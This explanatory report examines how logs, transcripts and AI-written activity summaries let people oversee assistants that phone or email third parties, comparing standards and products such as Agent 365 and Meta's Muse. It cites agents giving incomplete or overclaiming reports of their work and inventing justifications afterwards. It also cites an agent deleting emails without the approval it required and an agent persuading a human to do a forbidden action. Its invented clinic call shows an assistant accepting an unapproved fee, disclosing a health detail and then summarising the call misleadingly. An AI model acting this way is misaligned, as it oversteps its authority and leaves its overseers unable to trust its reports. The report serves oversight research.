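# Activity summaries as a means of overseeing AI assistants that deal with third parties

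## Who is involved and what gets recorded

AI assistants are software systems built on large language models to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation. Some of them deal with other people in the process, for example by phoning a garage, answering a customer's email or arranging a meeting with a colleague. The person who set the assistant up takes no part in these exchanges and usually learns of them later from an automatic log, a transcript or a short summary, often also written by an AI model. Anyone who wants to supervise the assistant, or to settle a dispute about something it said, has to rely largely on these records. The number of people affected has grown quickly. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta claims more than 10 million users for Muse, an assistant that can phone US businesses. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's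 new AI personal agent* names products from OpenAI and Google among Muse's competitors.

### The parties

Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, a personal-assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, the delivery man then asked Sanjeed to stop the AI calls because they came every minute and he could not work. The errand led to bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and an escalation to stop the calls.

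Sanjeed is the administrator in this story, the person or organisation that sets up an assistant and is responsible for it. (Researchers and companies also say owner, operator or agent manager.) Faff is the assistant. The courier is a third party, meaning anyone the assistant deals with who is not its administrator. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the service. In Mint's account, Sanjeed hears about the calls from the courier himself. That kind of oversight needs no record, but it works only when the third party knows whom to complain to.

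Providers classify the parties a little differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who converse with it. Other people in a conversation are non-principals, such as the other speaker when Claude translates for someone. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward non-principals, in a negotiation for instance, without representing their interests. A customer who writes to a shop's assistant is a user under this scheme, but she is still a third party for the purposes of oversight because she did not set the assistant up and does not receive its reports.

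The provider and the administrator also hold different evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing an AI agent back to the people who run it, assumes that the model's provider keeps a log for a limited time of each call's input, output, time, session identifier and account. The provider sees only what passes through its own interface, not the phone line, the email account or the other tools. It cannot tell whether the operator's software altered an incoming message before passing it on. An administrator may have the email without the model's input, and the provider may have only the input.

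Humans sometimes do part of the assistant's work. According to Mint, replies from the new messaging assistants may come from an AI, from human staff or from both. Shivam writes in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Google's phone-calling system Duplex used human operators for some calls it could not complete. If a record does not identify the speaker, its reader cannot tell from it who made a given promise.

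### The kinds of record

An event log is a time-stamped list of what the assistant received and did, which software writes automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample format for logging tasks that one AI agent gives to another. Each entry records the time, the identities of both agents, the task, the permissions in force, the duration in milliseconds and the outcome ("completed", "failed" or "rejected"). If an assistant's phone calls were logged this way, the administrator could see that a call to the dentist lasted four minutes and ended as "completed", but not that the assistant had agreed to a cancellation fee.

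For that she needs a transcript of what the assistant and the third party said to each other. In email and chat, the messages are the transcript, and both sides normally keep a copy. For phone calls, speech-recognition software has to produce the transcript, which will include anything the software misheard. A transcript ends when the conversation does, so it doesn't show whether the assistant then entered the right date in the calendar. She would find that in the event log.

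An activity summary is a short account of one or more interactions, written for a reader who was not present. It can be written by a human, a separate AI model, or the assistant whose conduct it describes. A summary written by the assistant is a self-report, and the assistant's errors can carry over into it. If the assistant mistook "Tuesday" for "Thursday" during a call, its self-report will give Thursday, with no sign of the error. A second model helps only if it reads something other than the self-report. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that, in automated checks generally, a different model may still rely on the same incomplete record, as may a human reviewer who receives only the actor's own summary.

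*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a study of coding agents, adds another record, the plan that an agent states before it starts. The agent writes both the plan and the self-report. The surrounding software writes the log as the agent acts, so the log can serve as a check on the other two.

All these records are divided into units, and the choice of unit affects what a reader can find. A session is the stretch of activity that a system treats as one unit, such as one email thread or one call. If Faff's software had produced a summary for each call to the courier, each might have been an accurate, harmless report that the assistant phoned to ask about the pickup. The nuisance was the number of calls, which no summary of a single call would have shown.

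### How this differs from an ordinary chatbot

Someone using a chatbot reads each answer and can object in the next message, but loses this check when an assistant deals with third parties for them. Anthropic observes that operators often do not follow conversations in real time, and tells Claude to assume that the operator is not a live participant unless the context indicates otherwise. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave AI agents their own email accounts and linked them to their owners through the chat service Discord. The agents answered routine emails alone and turned to their owners with edge cases and suspicious messages. Because the agent does the sorting, an owner who relies on it will not hear about a suspicious email that the agent has mistaken for a routine one.

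The administrator's absence is also what makes the product worth having. A New York insurance broker told Mint that his assistant had helped to sell his bed by talking to the buyer without involving him, and he meant it as praise. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, describe a roadmap for personal agents in four levels. At the highest, the human's work consists mainly of auditing after the fact, resolving disputes and updating policy. They propose to score agents by

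AOI = U − λP

where U is the net value of the agent's work on a scale from −1 to 1, P is the burden of human oversight, including the time spent on supervision, and λ is a positive weight. With U held fixed, every additional minute of supervision lowers the score. By this accounting a summary that takes thirty seconds to read beats a transcript that takes ten minutes, unless the longer reading improves the result. The formula puts the commercial case for summaries rather well. It also leaves something out. U counts value to the user less the agent's running costs, so the courier's lost working time appears in neither term.

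When the administrator does look, the summary may be the only thing she reads. Shi and DiFranzo name two dangers. The first is compression, in which a concise result can hide the decisive step. The second is substitution, in which the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that justify the action. Compression is easy to quantify. Across 5,115 coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the self-report mentioned on average about one in eleven logged actions. The share that a report leaves out is its omission. High omission is a fault only when the missing part includes something the reader would have acted on, since a summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless as a summary.

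The third party is in a weaker position than the administrator. She may not know that she is dealing with an AI or, if she does, what it can commit to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways such interactions fail, describes how, as agents become more autonomous, uncertainty about who an agent is extends to the capacity in which it acts and the authority its actions seem to carry. The third party also rarely sees the summary of what she said, so she usually cannot correct it if it records her "I'll check" as a "yes".

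Shi and DiFranzo looked for remedies in 63 public sources on AI agents, mostly research papers, with some product documentation and governance frameworks. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties. One clearly described how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review, but that source was general work on contestable AI, not a description of a running agent. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that they chose the sources for their detail and not as a representative sample, that one main coder did the classification, and that companies may have complaint procedures they do not publish. Even so, the count suggests that outsiders can find out little in advance about how to challenge an agent's actions.

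Some channels leave third parties with a better record than a phone call, after which they normally have only their memory. Meta labels the replies that its AI writes for businesses in customer chats, and the customer, the business and Meta can all see the conversation. If the customer and the business later disagree, both have the same text.

### Monitoring and accountability

People use these records both for monitoring, which means noticing a problem in time to do something about it, and for accountability, which means establishing afterwards what happened and who answers for it. On accountability, Shi and DiFranzo follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an actor accountable when it must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction or some other consequence. A log can provide evidence to such a forum but cannot replace it, so an organisation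 with perfect logs and nobody to hear complaints is not accountable to the people who complain.

The courier's case shows how much the requirements differ. To stop the calls, Sanjeed needed one line on his phone showing the number of calls to the same man in the past ten minutes. The count could have been imprecise, since an occasional false alarm would only have made him glance at his phone, and he could have deleted it the same evening. To sort out the bookings and the refund, he needed a record of which instruction led to which booking, and of what the assistant told each platform, when, and under whose authority. That record can be long and slow to read, but it must be complete on the disputed point and survive until the dispute arises, and the other side must have some reason to believe that nobody has altered it.

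A record can therefore be useful for stopping a mistake but not for settling a later dispute, or the reverse. Even a faultless summary can't stop a message sent at nine in the morning if it arrives at the end of the day, and a live alert that leaves no trace doesn't help a customer who complains in March about a call in January. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident record of what agents do, distinguishes three needs that are often conflated: knowing what happened, proving it to third parties, and verifying that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds. An administrator who trusts her own software can know what happened without being able to prove it, because her word or her assistant's summary may not satisfy anyone else.

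People who use a record for accountability also need different things from it. According to Shi and DiFranzo, auditors need the permissions and the version of the policy that applied. An affected third party may need only the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. A full log of an assistant's conversations is also a file on everyone it talked to, so keeping all of it and showing it to everyone would compromise those people's privacy. Shi and DiFranzo prefer several limited views of the same record, linked by a common identifier for each action.

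Some disputes require a record of the exact words. *Who Owns This Agent?* considers cases where an agent has harmed people who do not know who runs it. An authority acting for them, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, sends the vendor the content the agent received or produced, along with a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its logs for the matching call. Even a fair summary would give the vendor little to match.

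### Four questions for the evidence

Whether activity summaries work as a means of oversight breaks down into four narrower questions, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Does a record of the interaction exist?
2. Is the summary true to the record?
3. Does the reader notice what matters?
4. Can an affected outsider use the record?

Product documentation describes what companies say they keep, technical proposals describe what they should keep, and laws specify what they must keep. None of these establishes that a given call left a usable record. Case reports sometimes do, and they also reveal interactions that nobody noticed at the time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a woman in Portland whose Alexa speaker recorded a private conversation and sent it, unnoticed, to one of her husband's employees.

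Studies check whether summaries are true by comparing agents' reports with their logs. They look for omissions and for overclaiming, which is reporting work, checks or success that the log does not support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) traces the problem to reports that claim a broader outcome than the agent's real action supports. The equivalent on the phone would be an assistant that called the clinic, spoke to someone who promised to look into it, and then reported that it had booked an appointment.

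Researchers can study what readers notice through experiments and interviews with people who check agents' work, and through tests of monitors, which are separate automated systems that read an assistant's activity and flag or condense it for a human. An accurate summary does not help if the administrator skims past the one sentence that matters. Whether an outsider can use the record depends mostly on law and company practice, so the main evidence on that question comes from statutes and case reports, and experiments are of little use.

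Most of the measurements come from agents that write code or operate websites, partly because of what data researchers can obtain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered comparing their coding data with two collections of computer-use sessions but used neither. One contained no prose by the agent, and they did not process the other within the study period. Their results therefore concern only coding agents.

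Applying findings from coding sessions to conversations is a large extrapolation. A programmer who doubts a report can open the changed file or rerun the tests, but nobody can rerun a phone call, and even a transcript may not settle whether the receptionist agreed or was merely polite. Many logged actions in a coding session are trivial, such as opening a file to look at it, while a single sentence to a customer can commit a company to a refund. The omission figures could overstate the problem for a two-minute call, which a summary can cover almost completely, or understate it for a long negotiation. Studies in which assistants correspond with people, such as *Agents of Chaos*, would be a better guide, but there are few of them.

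## Proposals for what an activity record should contain

Early proposals described the activity record as a list of actions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, recommended that companies running AI agents give each user a ledger of what the agent has done. A ledger interrupts the work less than a request for approval before each step, so it can cover many more actions. But the user sees each action only after it has happened, so the paper says these actions should be easier to reverse than the ones that need approval. Phone calls fit this rule badly because the assistant can't take back what the other person has already heard.

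They also warned that an agent asked afterwards to justify its behaviour will probably make up a plausible reason. Any reasons in the record therefore have to be captured when the assistant acts. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper, Shavit (2024) said that users would need summaries once agents produced reasoning much faster than people could read it. He then asked what such a summary would hide and how reliable it would be.

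*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discussed activity logs alongside identifiers and real-time monitoring. Identifiers show others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring can stop an action as it happens and need not store anything. An activity log holds some of the agent's inputs and outputs. Its detail can range from high-level summaries to everything the agent does, and it may leave out actions below a chosen level of significance. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options to study and did not call for their immediate adoption. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that developers can design AI agents, unlike human ones, to record their activities automatically and in detail, but that visibility into what agents do remained limited.

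The 2026 proposals are more specific. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) defines named fields, signatures and storage, mainly for agents that write software. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) covers personal assistants and what gets lost when software condenses information.

### The fields

None of these proposals lists everything people would need to know about a conversation they did not hear. The following table combines fields from several proposals with others that are needed because the administrator was not present.

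| Field | What it holds | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The instruction, incoming message or scheduled task that started the interaction | To tell a bad instruction from bad execution |
| Third party and channel | The person or organisation, the number or address, and how the assistant found it | To get back to the right person and to know whether a second copy exists |
| AI disclosure | Whether, when and in what words the assistant said that it was an AI | To judge what the third party thought she was agreeing to |
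| Authority | The permission the assistant had, and the authority it claimed | To see whether a commitment went beyond the instructions |
| Personal data disclosed | What the assistant revealed, about whom and to whom | To limit the spread of information that nobody can retract |
| Claims and promises | Statements of fact and commitments, on both sides | To honour, correct or withdraw them before someone relies on them |
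| Requests and objections | What the third party asked for, refused or complained about | To answer someone who may have no other way to reach the administrator |
| Actions | Calls, messages, bookings and file changes, including failed attempts | To see effects that the conversation does not show |
| Outcome | What the other side confirmed, separately from what the assistant attempted | To tell "called the clinic" from "booked the appointment" |
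| Uncertainty | Misheard words, vague answers and guesses | To know what to check |
| Source links | The log entry or transcript line behind each sentence of the summary | To check one sentence without reading everything |

Ordinary security logging already covers part of this. CSF Tools' *Audit and Accountability*, a set of controls not specific to AI, calls for recording an event's type, time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of those associated with it. Recording the trigger as well is a small addition, but it matters for accountability. Chan and colleagues value logs partly because they tie an agent's behaviour to a particular choice by its user.

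Disclosure is harder to handle over the phone than online. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests that in high-stakes dealings, such as those involving money or private data, a third party could demand an identifier linked to a responsible human before the interaction starts. It adds that an agent could prove its identity by signing a message with a private cryptographic key. A receptionist on the phone can't check a signature, so the practical substitute is a record of what the assistant said about itself, and a reference number she can quote if she complains.

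Talebirad and colleagues want a personal agent to record the authorisation and outcome of each action. They cite a case in which an agent deleted emails in bulk after its software condensed its working context and dropped the user's requirement for approval. A permission stored in its own field would at least remain in the record, where the administrator could compare it with what the assistant did.

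Personal data needs its own field because a conventional log records when an assistant accesses the data but not when it discloses it. Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security includes "accessing or viewing personal information" among the events worth logging. An assistant that arranges appointments has to read its administrator's calendar, so an entry for that access will look routine. The harm comes later, when the assistant repeats what it read to someone else, which creates no new access entry.

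A record of promises should also include what the assistant asks other people to do. Shavit and his co-authors describe an agent that is not allowed to take a certain action but can send email, so it persuades a human to take the action. A log of the agent's own actions would then show one permitted email. The record should also include what third parties request, because most of them, unlike the courier in Bengaluru, can make their requests only to the assistant.

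### A call to a clinic

An invented case shows how much depends on which fields a record includes. On Monday morning Maria asks her assistant to move Tuesday's physiotherapy appointment to Friday. The assistant can read her calendar and make calls, and she has given it no instructions about fees. The event log below condenses the spoken parts.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:55:10 | Maria's instruction arrives |
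| 2 | 08:55:14 | Assistant reads her calendar, which also shows a first visit to a psychiatrist on Tuesday |
| 3 | 08:56:02 | Assistant phones the clinic on the number in her contacts |
| 4 | 08:56:24 | Assistant tells the receptionist that it is an AI calling for Maria |
| 5 | 08:57:05 | Receptionist asks the reason for the late change |
| 6 | 08:57:11 | Assistant gives the visit to the psychiatrist as the reason |
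| 7 | 08:57:40 | Receptionist explains that a late change counts as a cancellation and costs $60 |
| 8 | 08:57:46 | Assistant accepts the fee without asking Maria |
| 9 | 08:58:10 | Receptionist confirms Friday at 2 p.m. and offers to ask her manager to waive the fee |
| 10 | 08:58:31 | Call ends |
| 11 | 08:58:34 | Assistant updates the calendar and sets the task to "completed" |

Maria might receive this summary:

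> I moved your Tuesday physiotherapy appointment to Friday at 2 p.m. Your calendar is up to date.

Both sentences are true, and a check for overclaiming would pass them. Maria learns nothing about the fee or about what the receptionist now knows. A different summary of the same call would tell her:

> I moved your physiotherapy to Friday at 2 p.m. and accepted a $60 fee you had not approved, which the clinic may waive (entries 7 to 9). When the receptionist asked why, I told her about your visit to the psychiatrist (entries 5 and 6).

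The second version is twenty words longer, not counting the references. Maria can use it to contest the fee before the manager decides, and to ask the clinic to leave the psychiatrist out of her file. Both versions leave out that the assistant identified itself as an AI and that it took the number from her contacts. Those facts can stay in the log because knowing them wouldn't change what she does.

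Compulsory fields would make the first version harder to write. If the form has a line for personal data disclosed, the assistant must either report that it mentioned the psychiatrist or enter "none". Leaving out the disclosure would then require a false statement, which software can check against entry 6 of the log, where the disclosure is recorded. This works only if the assistant recognises the disclosure, and one that saw nothing wrong with mentioning the psychiatrist may not think of it as personal data afterwards either.

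### Links from summary to source

Talebirad and colleagues explain that condensing information to answer one question can remove the evidence needed to answer another. Maria can learn from the short message when her appointment is, but not what the clinic knows about her. They therefore want summaries suited to the task and, where the user's policy allows it, a way to trace them back to the source material.

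They also use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to set a limit on what a personal assistant can do:

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

The assistant's action A cannot reveal more about the user's situation S than the assistant's observations H do. In symbols, I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The same theorem covers a summary M that a program writes from a log L alone, so I(Q; M) ≤ I(Q; L) for any question Q about the call. If the log never recorded the words spoken, a better summarising model can't recover them. A self-report can contain more than the log, since the assistant may still have the conversation in its memory, but then nobody can check the report against the log.

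A summary is easy to check when its claims link to their sources. Talebirad and colleagues argue that a summary should keep its source provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, so that a reader can trace a claim after compression. They also want a user's withdrawal of data to apply to the summaries that depend on it. If Maria deletes the psychiatrist from her records, her software can't reliably find the summaries that mention the psychiatrist unless they link to their sources.

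Links do little to reveal omissions, however. The misleading summary could cite entry 9 for its first sentence and entry 11 for its second, and both citations would be correct. Finding what it omits requires starting from the log and checking which entries the summary does not cite. No sentence cites entry 6, which contains a disclosure, or entry 8, which contains a payment. Software could list such entries beneath the summary, provided they have already been labelled as disclosures or payments.

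### What the technical standards ask for

The most detailed public checklist is the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a community that publishes security standards. Version 1.0 has 191 testable requirements in twelve chapters, one of them on monitoring and logging. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. The first applies to every AI system, the second to customer-facing systems and those that handle personal data, and the third to critical infrastructure and similar cases.

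Kainan and Hershman quote two of the logging requirements. Under requirement 12.1.1, testers verify that logs capture AI interactions "with session context and AI-specific telemetry". Under requirement 12.4.2, when a system proactively takes a security-critical action, the audit log must include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result. The second requirement would expose the missing approval at entry 8 of the clinic call only if someone classified a $60 fee as security-critical.

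The standard's treatment of content is more awkward for Maria. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a partly Japanese text that appears to translate a draft from before version 1.0, shows the approach, though the final wording may differ. At the first level, the draft requires metadata such as the time, user and session identifiers, model version and safety filter decisions, but excludes the content of prompts and responses by default. At the second level, it allows full content only after a security-relevant event, or where explicit consent and a documented legal basis require it.

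Such a log would record that Maria's assistant ran a session at 08:56 and that no filter objected. It would not include the psychiatrist or the fee, so by the inequality above, no summary written from it could reveal them. The design is reasonable for catching attackers while storing little private data, but poor for catching a polite assistant that oversteps its instructions. OWASP says that the standard is not a governance framework and refers readers to other bodies for governance.

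ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. FINOS's *AI System Observability*, guidance for the financial sector, cites the standard's control A.6.2.8 as the basis for logging and audit trails. Kainan and Hershman point out that the standard does not specify a log for agent sessions, so two companies that follow it may keep quite different records.

According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), OWASP, the US standards institute NIST and five other organisations formed a group in April 2026 to coordinate their guidance on AI security. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems. Neither announcement establishes an agreed format for recording conversations with third parties.

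### Signed records

Kainan and Hershman propose a four-step scheme for a record that someone other than its keeper can verify. Both work at JFrog, a software company whose storage service appears in their examples. They describe the scheme's components but do not report that any are in operation.

1. A collector outside the agent's control writes a log of each session, with the prompts, the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and its replies.
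2. When the task is finished, software computes a digest of each log. A digest is a short string calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The software puts the digests into a statement that also names the model stack, the result, the start and end times and an accountable owner, and then signs it.
4. A registry stores the logs and the statement, and an automatic gate checks them before the work moves to its next stage.

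The first step matches an established rule in GovTech Singapore's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of government controls that tells agencies to store logs in a separate system from the one being audited, to make tampering less likely.

For assistants that deal with outsiders, the most useful idea here is the process, which groups every session that contributes to one outcome. If Faff's software had treated the courier booking as one process, all the calls to the same man would have appeared together. The owner field is also useful, because it is compulsory.

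The paper's customer-support example is less reassuring. An agent denies a refund under a 14-day policy and closes the case in 17 seconds, with the result "COMPLETED". The owner is a shared address for the support platform, and there is no human reviewer. The form requires a ticket number and an order number but has no field for the customer's objections. If she argued that the parcel had arrived late, only the session log would show it.

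Kainan and Hershman state that a signature shows who produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents are true or complete. Maria's misleading summary would pass every cryptographic check, and a session that never reached the collector leaves no trace.

The gate is also a poor fit for conversations. Software can be held in a queue until its record passes inspection, but the harm in the clinic call occurred at entries 6 and 8, while the receptionist was still on the line. Kainan and Hershman list real-time gating as future work.

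### The case for recording everything

It would be simpler to keep everything and decide later what matters, and Chan and colleagues give a good reason to do so. They imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and assesses their performance. Bias might become visible only across many decisions, long after each one had seemed acceptable. Investigators might then need the agent's logs even after it had been replaced, linked to the logs of its replacement. In Maria's case, a full recording could show whether the assistant accepted the fee or only acknowledged it.

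The drawbacks of a detailed record affect different people. The first is the time it takes to read. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* notes that agents can produce thousands of words for each action, and that users may not have time to go through the logs. This is mainly a problem for monitoring, because an administrator who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to open the logs. An investigator who knows the date of a call can search even a very large archive.

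Activity records also create a security risk. Talebirad and colleagues observe that a breach exposes both the stored data and what software has inferred from it, so both need the same protection. Even the accurate summary adds to this risk. Maria's visit to the psychiatrist was in her calendar, and it is now also in the log, the transcript and a message on her phone that a colleague might see.

An activity record may also include people who did not choose to be recorded, such as the receptionist whose voice is stored. Talebirad and colleagues note that the user of a continuous recording device cannot consent for bystanders. Chan and colleagues add that detailed records of agents may amount to records of their users, which companies or governments could use for surveillance. Privacy statutes also limit such records.

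### Ways to keep less

One answer is to give each reader a limited view of the full record, as Shi and DiFranzo prefer. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail a party may see from how many records it may see, and would limit both to the minimum needed for a legitimate purpose. Maria would get the summary and could open any entry. The clinic would get the disclosure, the fee and the confirmation. A researcher would get only totals. Talebirad and colleagues use a similar layered arrangement in Organizm, their prototype assistant, where short index files summarise the fuller notes beneath them. However, an agent reads those files, and the prototype's only reported user is one of the paper's authors. Layers reduce the amount of reading and limit who sees what, but the full record still exists and could be stolen.

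Redaction removes sensitive material before storage. The OWASP draft requires automatic masking of personal data in prompts and outputs, and GitLab's *LLM logging* tells developers not to log user inputs or complete prompts containing user data without explicit permission. Crude masking would defeat the purpose of an assistant's activity record, because deleting "psychiatrist" from entry 6 also deletes the evidence that the assistant disclosed it. A label such as "health information about the administrator, given to the clinic" would still alert Maria to the disclosure. It would not show whether the clinic had heard about her psychiatrist or a sprained ankle, so she would need brief access to the original words.

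Another possibility is to store full content only when something important happens. The OWASP draft does this for security events. An equivalent for conversations would have to recognise money, promises, personal data and objections during the call. Chan and colleagues mention a cruder version from finance, in which the US commodities regulator collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. A dollar threshold would work for the fee but not for the health detail.

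Short retention limits how long a leak or misuse can do harm. Chan and colleagues found that even Google's "no-logging" option for its language models kept logs for 72 hours. Three days would be enough if Maria read an honest summary that evening, but not if she first saw the fee on next month's bill. Kainan and Hershman suggest that the signed statement can outlast a deleted log. The surviving digest could then confirm that someone else's copy matched the original exactly. If no copy remained, the digest would show only that the log had once existed, and the links in Maria's summary would no longer work.

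Setting a different retention period for each field is probably the most workable compromise. The exact words about the fee could be kept until Maria had paid it or the clinic had waived it, while the audio and the small talk were deleted within days. Someone would still have to choose which words to keep before anyone knew what the dispute was about.

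## What current products record and show

Microsoft and OpenAI offer organisations AI agents whose work a manager or IT administrator can look up afterwards. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sell personal assistants that give the user some view of the assistant's activity. The companies' documentation is good evidence of what a customer should find in these records but not of how well the records work, because a company can truthfully promise an AI-generated summary without knowing how often the summary is wrong.

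### Records for organisations

Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing AI agents inside an organisation, keeps a record much like a form with named fields. It divides an agent's work into sessions. Microsoft defines a session as everything from the trigger, such as an email or a chat message, through every action until the session ends. In Outlook, everything in the same email thread belongs to one session. In Word and PowerPoint, a session covers a comment and whatever relates to it. Teams chats have no natural boundary, so a session there ends after 30 minutes of inactivity.

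These rules affect what an administrator can notice. Suppose a warehouse worker argues with a purchasing agent about a late delivery. If they argue by email for six weeks, the whole argument is one session, and the summary may leave out a promise from the first week because it also has to cover everything that came later. If they argue in Teams and he takes an hour to answer each message, every reply opens a new session. Each summary might then mention one complaint, but none would show that he has complained four times.

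For each session, the record gives a title, a start time, a link to the application and a status (Running, Completed or Failed). It also gives the trigger and lists actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. The agent's "thought process" is an optional field. The record also includes an AI-generated summary of the session's "intent or activity".

A stated intent doesn't show what happened. "Reschedule the physiotherapy appointment" describes the intent of Maria's call to the clinic, and it would be just as true if nobody had answered the phone. The status doesn't settle what happened either. Microsoft's page does not define "Completed", and Maria's assistant had set its own task to "completed" after accepting an unapproved fee. The page also lists no field for the other person's identity, for promises, or for whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI. A manager would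 have to read the correspondence to find these things out.

The agent manager, whom the organisation assigns in its Microsoft account directory, can see all of an agent's sessions in Teams. Microsoft 365 administrators can monitor every agent through Defender, the company's security product. The page says in one place that ordinary users can see the activity from their own sessions, and in another that non-managers cannot see the agent's activity at all. Either way, a colleague who gives the agent a sales figure can't see if it misquotes her to her boss in another session. The page describes no view for people outside the organisation.

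The log also depends on the agent's developer. Microsoft tells managers who cannot see a trigger or an action to ask the developer whether the agent logs it correctly. A gap in the log can therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that the developer forgot to log what it did. The manager cannot tell which from the log, and the developer they have to ask may have made the mistake.

OpenAI's workspace agents are shared assistants for organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. They can work on a schedule and answer people in Slack, a workplace chat service. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, the compliance logs record the start and the completion or failure of each run, the messages the agent writes, its requests to connected apps, and its use of skills and memory. They also record changes to the agent and to the triggers that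 start it.

OpenAI exports the logs as files that nobody can edit afterwards. Each file covers roughly ten minutes, and 99 percent of events should reach the log within half an hour. That is quick enough for an investigation the same afternoon but too slow to interrupt a conversation like Maria's call, which lasted two and a half minutes. The system delivers each event at least once, so the same event can arrive twice with the same identifier, and the customer's software has to remove the duplicates. Otherwise, a count of the assistant's calls to a courier could be too high.

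OpenAI's overview does not make clear whether the logs keep a third party's words. The list of events includes "agent-authored messages" but no incoming ones. If a customer's email reached the agent through a connected mailbox, the log would record the request to that mailbox, but the only stored data OpenAI mentions for such requests is metadata. OpenAI also offers "traces for every run of every agent", which might contain the customer's text, but the overview does not define "traces". On the narrowest reading, the log could contain the agent's "Yes, we can refund that" without the customer's question. The administrator would have to find the question in the mailbox or in Slack, if nobody had deleted it.

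In Slack, it can also be unclear on whose authority an agent is acting. OpenAI explains that agents generally use a shared connection to other apps, because Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person who gives an instruction. If three employees ask the same agent to write to a supplier, the supplier may see one sender. The organisation therefore needs the run's record to show which employee asked, but the overview does not specify whether it does.

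### Calls that come back as transcripts

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026 as a personal assistant for the general public. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises users "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that the user can watch the browser Muse works in. Meta's announcement does not list what the trail contains or how long it is kept. It also doesn't mention phone calls, a feature Meta extended to more users about a week later.

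To have Muse make a call, the user describes the task by text or voice. As Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* explains, Muse then identifies the business, finds its number and chooses which details to pass on. It dials, works through the menus and waits on hold. Muse then "reports back with a transcript and a summary", according to an internal Meta post quoted in Koebler's (2026) 404 Media article, *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*.

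This is a sensible pairing. Maria could read the summary in a few seconds and, if anything seemed odd, search the transcript for "fee". But Muse's choice of which details to pass on, which would have embarrassed her, comes partly before the call. If the audit trail showed those details as part of what Muse "plans to do", she could remove the mention of the psychiatrist before Muse dialled. It is unclear from what Meta published at the launch whether the audit trail shows them.

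Little public information is available about the calls. Da Costa's *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses* reports that when the feature reached all paying US subscribers in November, Meta had not publicly documented all of the feature's limitations and call-handling policies. The article's account of the transcript and summary relies on reporting about the same internal post.

Muse users can also connect a separate phone service from the company Bland. If they ask "What did they say on my last call?", Muse reads the transcript and an analysis of it. Bland allows outgoing calls of up to 60 minutes and up to 100 texts a day, and it automatically answers replies to those texts. At 150 words a minute, an hour's call would produce a transcript of about 9,000 words, which few people will read to check on a dental appointment. A user who never asks what the other side said may not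 learn of a problem until the other side contacts her.

The businesses that Muse phones don't always hear the same thing. Engadget describes a call to a Volvo dealership that Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee, shared online as a recreation. Muse told the dealership that it was calling on his behalf and transcribing the call, but did not explicitly identify itself as an AI. Another employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up on Muse "when they hear it is AI", according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, which carries a Reuters report. An assistant that is open about being an AI may therefore complete fewer calls, which gives its provider a reason to keep the disclosure vague. The transcript would at least let the user check the exact words. The dealership knows that a transcript exists, but Engadget mentions no offer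 of a copy. (Whether such a notice satisfies the law on recording is a separate matter.)

Google has comparable products. Engadget names "Call For Me" on Pixel phones, and Tom's Guide lists a Google calling feature alongside those of Genspark, Instinct and CALL-E. Neither source describes what record users of these services get after a call.

Later in 2026, Meta plans to introduce Muse Confidential VM, which encrypts the assistant's whole cloud computer, including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta would have no access. This would protect the user and the people she deals with from a provider that might snoop or handle their data carelessly. It could also block the tracing that *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes, in which the provider searches its logs for the message that harmed someone. If the only full record is encrypted with the user's key, a third party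 with a complaint about the assistant would need the user to unlock it.

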